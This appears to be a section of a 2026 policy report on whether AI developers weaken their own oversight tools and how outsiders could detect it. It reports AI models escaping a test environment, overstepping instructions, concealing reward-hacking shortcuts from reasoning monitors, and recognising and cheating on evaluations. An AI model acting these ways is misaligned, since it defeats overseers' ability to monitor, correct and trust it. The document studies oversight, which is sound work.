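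Anthropic's change is the clearest. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. A company that watermarks its text faces the same problem if its rivals do not. The argument suits Anthropic commercially, but it would also justify a pause that bound everybody, and Anthropic called for a global one that June. That call commits it to little while nobody else has agreed to pause.

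In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but his account is unusually direct testimony that a commercial incentive can put pressure on the people who interpret a test.

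It also complicates the criticism of weaker promises. If a bad result would force the company to stop, employees have a reason to read an unclear result as a good one. They can report bad results more freely when no fixed consequence follows, but those results may then change less. The new policy might therefore make Anthropic's evaluations more honest but less useful.

### Fear of accidents, lawsuits and resignations

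Developers also have good reasons to want strong oversight. An accident can bring lawsuits, scare away customers and drive out staff, all of which raise *D* in the earlier example. Managers who think AI could cause a catastrophe also want to protect themselves and their families.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 supports this. In July its models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI later said it restarted the large run on 28 August.

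OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its instructions to finish a task. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI told the public the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that had built its tests to be easy would be unlikely to fail its own model so close to launch, so this is the best evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants weak evaluations. Still, outsiders can't count the models that should have failed but passed, and scrapping an update probably costs less than scrapping a new generation.

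Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored all the training in which models could use tools. It extended the monitoring afterwards. It may have underestimated the danger, or it may have been unwilling to bear the cost until the danger became embarrassing. In either case, fear of an accident led OpenAI to improve its oversight mainly after one had happened.

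Fear of liability is also weakest, relative to the damage, for the worst disasters. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so any damage beyond that adds nothing to *D*. Managers' fear for their own lives doesn't have this limit, but those who expect a rival to build the same dangerous system anyway may think that waiting would make them little safer.

Losing staff is a more immediate threat. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if it did not pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several other senior people had recently left. But resignations don't always make a company more cautious. When Sutskever and Leike left in 2024, OpenAI disbanded their team.

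The pauses did not satisfy David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He quit, and on 3 October 2026 published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling the company's culture "broken". Robinson argued that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

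OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) adds that the company had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. Both OpenAI and Robinson could be right, because the reply describes what the company was doing that autumn, while Robinson was complaining about habits formed over years.

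Robinson knew the safety reports from the inside, so his criticism is more credible than most. He did not accuse anyone of weakening a test on purpose, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices". His account suggests that they were rushed. Haste can leave a company with the same poor oversight as a wish to avoid bad news, and both may have the same commercial causes.

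### What it means when a developer admits a weakness

Developers have published many findings that make their own tools or models look bad. In October 2026, Google reported a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the model's improvement.

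Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult. The interpretability team was turning to tools that might improve safety within 18 months, including some that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

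These admissions are more consistent with oversight being difficult than with developers sabotaging their own tools. A company that weakens a safety tool usually benefits only while other people think the tool works. Volkswagen concealed its software from regulators, and Meta did not disclose how few teenagers had turned on its break reminders. A developer that says its monitor is unreliable gives up that benefit and invites demands for something better.

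Suppose 20 of 100 weak tools are weak on purpose. If their developers admit the weakness in one case out of five, and the developers of the other 80 admit it in three out of five, there will be 4 admissions from the first group and 48 from the second. Only about 8 percent of the tools with an admitted weakness would then be weak on purpose, compared with 20 percent of all the weak tools. These figures are invented, but an admitted weakness should be less likely than average to be deliberate as long as developers who weaken their tools on purpose admit weaknesses less often than honest developers do.

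A company's admission that its tool has a weakness is weaker evidence when the company loses little by making it. Researchers elsewhere might have found the weakness anyway, and a published warning can help a company in court. Google also benefited from its account, which supported its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. More importantly, a company can be honest about a tool's quality and still underfund it. OpenAI openly said that nobody had a solution to the very hard problem its superalignment team was working on, but the team still didn't get the chips it was due.

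Developers have also helped other people find faults in their models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model holds many simulated conversations with the model being tested, and a third model scores the results. Anyone can use it on Anthropic's models or a competitor's. A company that wanted to keep model testing weak would have had little reason to release such a tool. Releasing it was not much of a sacrifice, however, because Anthropic's newest model scored slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5 in Anthropic's first results.

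A few months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had let each other test their models for flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published what they found. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as its own or better overall, an inconvenient result for a company known for safety. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could embarrass the companies without delaying a launch. The exercise is better evidence that the companies will reveal problems than that they will let someone else delay a product.

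### The nearest cases to a deliberately weak tool

No public document or test shows that an AI developer built an oversight tool to fail, so there is no known equivalent of Volkswagen's defeat device, the software that cheated emissions tests. The best-documented case of underfunding is OpenAI's superalignment team. In most of the other suspicious cases, a company had a working rule or test and interpreted it in its own favor.

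Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes several cases. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. A later model scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. A single score just under a limit could easily be chance, unlike the many drug acquisitions that bunched just below the threshold for notifying the authorities. The coding model is stronger evidence, because the test gave a clear result and xAI released the model anyway.

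Google's case is less clear. In February 2026 it updated a version of Gemini, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test. The model it was supposedly based on had scored 31.1 percent. Google's policy requires new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said that the earlier evaluations still applied, and then that it had run additional ones and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. If so, Google met the requirement but gave outsiders no way to verify that it had.

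The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "high" capability in cybersecurity. Critics said its policy therefore required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Such a measure may well be hard to develop, but on OpenAI's reading, the company did not have to add the safeguards as long as it lacked a good test, which gave it less reason to develop one.

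## How outsiders can detect a deliberately weak tool

To prove that a company weakened a tool on purpose, an outsider must show that the company could have done better at a reasonable cost and that it chose not to. Most tests address only the first point, and each can wrongly suggest guilt or innocence.

| What to measure | Access needed | Why an honest developer could fail | How a deliberately weak tool could pass |
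|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the released tool and the company's internal version | Internal tools, or staff who have used them | The internal version costs too much to run for everyone | The company never builds a better version |
| Gap between the tool and the best rival or open tool | Both tools, with the same inputs and settings | The rival had more skill, data or time | The rivals have the same incentive, so their tools are weak too |
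| Differences between regions with different rules | An account in each region | A local law forbids the feature | The tool is equally weak everywhere |
| Differences between tests and ordinary use | Ordinary accounts, or records of real use | Ordinary use is harder than any test | The tool is weak in both |
| Money, computing power and staff, compared with what the company claimed | Budgets and records of computer use | The work turned out to be cheaper than expected | The company counts unrelated work as safety work |
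| Default settings and the share of people who use the feature | The product itself, plus the company's usage figures | People don't want the feature | Everybody has the feature, but it does little |
| Reasons given in internal documents | A court, a regulator or a whistleblower | One employee's careless remark looks like company policy | Managers avoid writing down their reasons |

### Comparing the tool with a better one

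The best comparison for a company's product is the version its own staff use, because it rules out a lack of skill as the reason the product is weak. Suppose staff use a monitor that catches 90 percent of an AI agent's dangerous actions, while customers get one that catches 60 percent. The company evidently knows how to build the better monitor, but that monitor might double the cost of each task if it uses a second large model to read everything the agent does. Outsiders therefore need to know how much the internal version costs to run as well as how well it works.

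A recent example involves a report rather than a tool. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

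The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it sounded more reassuring than the private statement, and only someone who had seen both could notice the difference.

Comparisons with a rival's tool are easier to arrange, but they can mislead when the two tools are set to different false-alarm rates. Suppose one company's detector catches 95 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones, while another's catches 80 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent. If each detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, most of the 15-point gap in catch rates comes from the first detector's looser setting, because resetting it to flag only 1 percent of human essays would cut its catch rate to about 83 percent.

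A fair comparison can also miss a weakness that the whole industry shares. Tools from firms with no chatbot to protect, such as independent detectors of AI writing, are therefore a better standard where they exist.

Comparing a tool across regions requires the least access. Anyone with accounts in two countries could confirm that OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU. But the comparison becomes useless if a company responds by offering the weaker version everywhere the law allows.

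### Test conditions and ordinary use

Researchers caught Volkswagen by driving its cars on the road as well as testing them in a laboratory. Outsiders can test an AI tool in a similar way by sending the same requests through an evaluator's account and through ordinary accounts.

A gap between how an AI model behaves in tests and in use is harder to interpret than the one at Volkswagen, where someone had to write the software that recognised the test. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly cheat and notice when someone is evaluating them. Even an honest developer's model could therefore behave well in the test and badly afterwards.

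Testers can help separate the two explanations by changing one detail at a time. If a monitor catches more problems when identical text comes from an evaluator's account, the text cannot explain the difference. The company's systems must be treating the accounts differently, and the company should be able to say why. For example, evaluators may have a newer version. If the gap appears only when a request sounds like an exam question, the model more likely learned in training to behave differently on tests.

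Ordinary use is also hard for testers to imitate. For example, ChatGPT's alerts to parents seemed to work better on accounts that testers had used for weeks than on new ones.

### A randomised test by YouTube's users

Outsiders can sometimes run a proper experiment without the company's help. In 2022 the non-profit Mozilla Foundation tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons stop unwanted recommendations. It recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube.

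The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the new button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as "Dislike". In a control group, pressing it sent nothing, so it worked like a placebo. The sixth group never saw the button.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains how the researchers then checked whether YouTube kept recommending videos similar to those people had rejected. Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, and Mozilla used their judgements to train a model to assess the rest. In the control group, about 2.3 percent of later recommendations were too similar to a rejected video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports what share of these unwanted recommendations each YouTube button prevented.

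| YouTube's button | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

If these shares applied to the 2.3 percent, someone who sent no feedback would see 23 unwanted videos in the next 1,000 recommendations, compared with about 13 for someone who used the best button and about 20 for someone who pressed "Not interested."

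Unwanted recommendations became rarer over time even in the control group, perhaps because YouTube gives less weight to old interests. Without this group, whose button was a placebo, the researchers might have credited YouTube's buttons with that decline. Volunteers who install such an extension probably care more about their recommendations than most people do, but random assignment made the groups comparable.

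According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, YouTube objected that the researchers had misunderstood the buttons, which apply to a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. This is a reasonable objection to the main result, since someone who rejects one list of horror films may be happy to see another. The "Don't recommend channel" button did better at blocking the channel itself. Videos from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4 percent of recommendations to 0.1 percent, and some of the remaining recommendations may have gone to people who later watched the channel again.

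Mozilla's experiment measured the effect of YouTube's buttons and not the reasons for it, so it can't show that YouTube was "not really that interested" in what its users want, as Mozilla concluded. It did show that feedback was harder to give than it needed to be. YouTube's controls took at least two clicks, while Mozilla's took one. Among all but the heaviest users, people with Mozilla's button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 23 for people without it. Those with the button did not watch significantly fewer videos, so YouTube might have lost little by making its buttons easier to reach. It might have lost more if the buttons had also worked better.

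Researchers could test a chatbot's break reminders in the same way, with a browser extension that hides them from half the volunteers and records how long everyone chats. The extension would not work in a phone app, and the chatbot company's terms of service might forbid it. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* recommends that lawmakers give public-interest researchers legal protection.

### Spending, adoption and internal documents

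Outsiders can compare a firm's spending with its claims only if the claims are precise enough to check, and even OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power was too vague. They should therefore ask how many staff and computing hours a named project used, and what its leaders had requested.

Anyone can check a tool's default settings, but outsiders usually need the company's data to learn how many people use it. Court filings about Instagram disclosed usage figures and some of the managers' reasons for leaving features off, neither of which could have been found by testing the app.

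Internal documents are the most direct evidence of intent. But the lawyers who publish them choose the most damaging passages, and large companies produce so many messages that someone will have written something foolish. A record of the decision is much stronger evidence than a remark by someone who was not responsible for it. The absence of such a record proves little, since managers who expect lawsuits may prefer to talk in person.

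### Combining several signs

No single sign is likely to show whether a tool is weak on purpose, but several together can. Suppose an outsider initially estimates that 20 of every 100 weak tools are weak on purpose. Suppose also that 14 of those 20 (70 percent) and 16 of the other 80 (20 percent) do much worse than a rival's tool in a fair comparison. A tool with this result then has a 14 in 30, or 47 percent, chance of being deliberately weak.

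Now add a second sign that is five times likelier in deliberate cases, for example because 50 percent of them show it, compared with 10 percent of innocent ones. If the two signs are independent, 7 deliberate cases and 1.6 innocent ones will show both, and the chance rises to 81 percent. In general, each independent sign multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two frequencies:

(20/80) × (70/20) × (50/10) = 4.375,

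and odds of 4.375 to 1 are a probability of 81 percent.

In practice, the signs are often not independent. A company that honestly decided to spend its money elsewhere would probably have both a small team and a worse tool than its rivals. Suppose that, among tools that already show the first sign, the second appears in 80 percent of deliberate cases and 40 percent of innocent ones. The second sign is then only twice as likely in a deliberate case, so it raises the chance of intent from 47 percent to 64 percent, rather than to the 81 percent it would reach if the signs were independent. If the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds no information and the chance stays at 47 percent.

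The starting point matters as well. Someone who began at 5 percent would reach only 48 percent after two independent signs.

A critic who runs many tests and reports only the worst result can also mislead people. If an innocent tool has a 20 percent chance of failing any one test, it has a 79 percent chance of failing at least one of seven independent tests. Even if a deliberately weak tool fails each test 70 percent of the time, a reader who initially saw a 20 percent chance of intent should raise that estimate only to about 24 percent after learning that the tool failed at least one test. Researchers should therefore announce which tests they will run and publish all the results.

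All these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often deliberately weak tools show each sign. The arithmetic is mainly useful for judging how much a new piece of evidence should change someone's mind.

### Who can look inside

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers to inspect general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Providers' obligations had already applied for a year by then (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Refusing an information request can itself bring a fine, The Next Web reports.

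These powers could let the Commission compare a released model with the company's internal records, which most outsiders can't do. But it needs to know what to ask for and have staff who can understand the answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Other bodies enforce other parts of the AI Act, so a complaint about a particular tool may not go to the Commission.

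Government AI institutes have more technical experience but usually depend on the companies' cooperation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, and works on shared testing methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British and American institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

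OpenAI has proposed requiring a US government test before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under this proposal the testers could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. A developer that wanted weak oversight would then benefit if the government testing institute were understaffed.

Whistleblowers can reveal what an inspector would not think to ask for. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. An engineer who knew that a break reminder was deliberately weak would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected law-breaking. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, so they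 should protect someone who reports that a company's watermark does not meet the Act's requirements.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin only after someone claims to have been harmed. Judges may seal documents to protect trade secrets, and a settlement can end a case before the most important witnesses testify.

### How independent are the evaluators?

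Companies also invite outside evaluators in on negotiated terms. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove private information about themselves from it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses limits of this arrangement. A company could withdraw without the public learning about it, at any time before it approved the use of its private information. A company with something to hide has the most reason to do so. METR also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. This restraint was reasonable for a pilot, but comparing companies is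 one of the best ways to find a tool that is weaker than it needs to be.

The terms have varied since then. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but a company that wanted to hide a weakness could also give it.

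METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

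Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR doesn't seem to be operationally independent, because it can't examine private models unless their developers let it. Several developers also give METR free use of their models.

Some other evaluators complained to Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share a single connection with a cap on its use, so they reach the cap before finishing a large test. Chan said that because developers grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

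Some proposals would loosen this dependence. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. A common fund would reduce only the financial dependence, however, because a company could still give an unwelcome evaluator poor access.

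Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to rule out deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels was feasible in January 2026. Today's outside reviews are therefore better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate concealment.

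### Keeping the tests current

A test that everyone knows soon becomes less informative. Developers may train on its questions, deliberately or because the answers are on the internet. Models also improve until nearly all of them get top marks. Replacing the test can be expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

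Keeping the questions secret slows this process but makes it harder for others to check the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started to test models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the Canadian government's AI institute favours publishing an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive details.

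Evaluators could also replace a fifth of the test questions each year and publish the retired ones. If a safety filter then blocked 92 percent of the published dangerous requests but only 70 percent of equally difficult new ones, its developer had probably fitted it to the old test, though the gap wouldn't show whether this was deliberate.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would put evaluators inside AI companies. They would have "employee-like access" and would verify the company's safety practices and risk controls. Embedded evaluators are one of five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower development of the most advanced models. A federal agency or an organisation licensed by the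 government could carry out the separate external audits, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

Anthropic had already begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

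Evaluators with this access could run several tests that are nearly impossible without it. They could try the internal version of a tool, check how much computing power a safety team received, and ask engineers why a feature was late. But six people can't examine everything at a large company, and they may come to see its problems the way its staff do.

Amodei earlier compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot send its supervisors away, while Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. A law could fix that weakness and limit redactions, but it would not by itself supply enough qualified evaluators or end their friendships with the people they check.

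Anthropic may have a commercial reason to want such a law, since it already bears some of the costs the law would impose on its rivals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals got a cool reception outside the company.

### What developers could publish in advance

A developer could make deliberate weakness easier to see by saying, before it releases a tool, what the tool should do. For a watermark detector, it might publish:

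- the share of passages it should detect, at a stated length and rate of false alarms, both before and after editing
- which users and countries the watermark will cover, whether it will be on by default, and who may use the detector
- how well the best internal version works, and why the released one differs
- the staff and computing power assigned to the project, and what its leaders asked for
- the result that would count as failure, and the date of the next outside test

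Committing in advance stops a company from redefining the tool's purpose after a bad result. Mozilla similarly suggested that YouTube tell people that "Don't recommend channel" will reliably reduce videos from that channel but may not affect similar ones. If YouTube had said so beforehand, the two sides would have had less to argue about. METR (2025) has contributed to two standards for AI evaluations: STREAM, which covers what companies should disclose about their tests, and AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence and access.

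A company that wanted a weak tool could still announce a low target. Outsiders could then compare it with what rivals promise and ask about it before the tool has harmed anyone. Some details would have to stay private, because a precise account of what a monitor misses would help people evade it. An evaluator could check those details and publish only whether the tool met its target.

Regulators can require better performance without proving intent. The limit on nitrogen oxides applied to Volkswagen's cars regardless of what its engineers intended, and Meta's settlement caps the error rate of its age checks, whatever the cause of the errors. A similar rule could require a watermark detector to identify a given share of unedited watermarked text, with an independent tester choosing the passages.

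Such a rule would also penalise an honest developer that couldn't solve a hard problem, so the required level should be one that somebody has already reached under realistic conditions. The rule would have to measure the outcome people care about, such as how long teenagers spend on an app, rather than how many reminders they see. Evidence of intent could then affect the size of the penalty or whether individual managers face prosecution.
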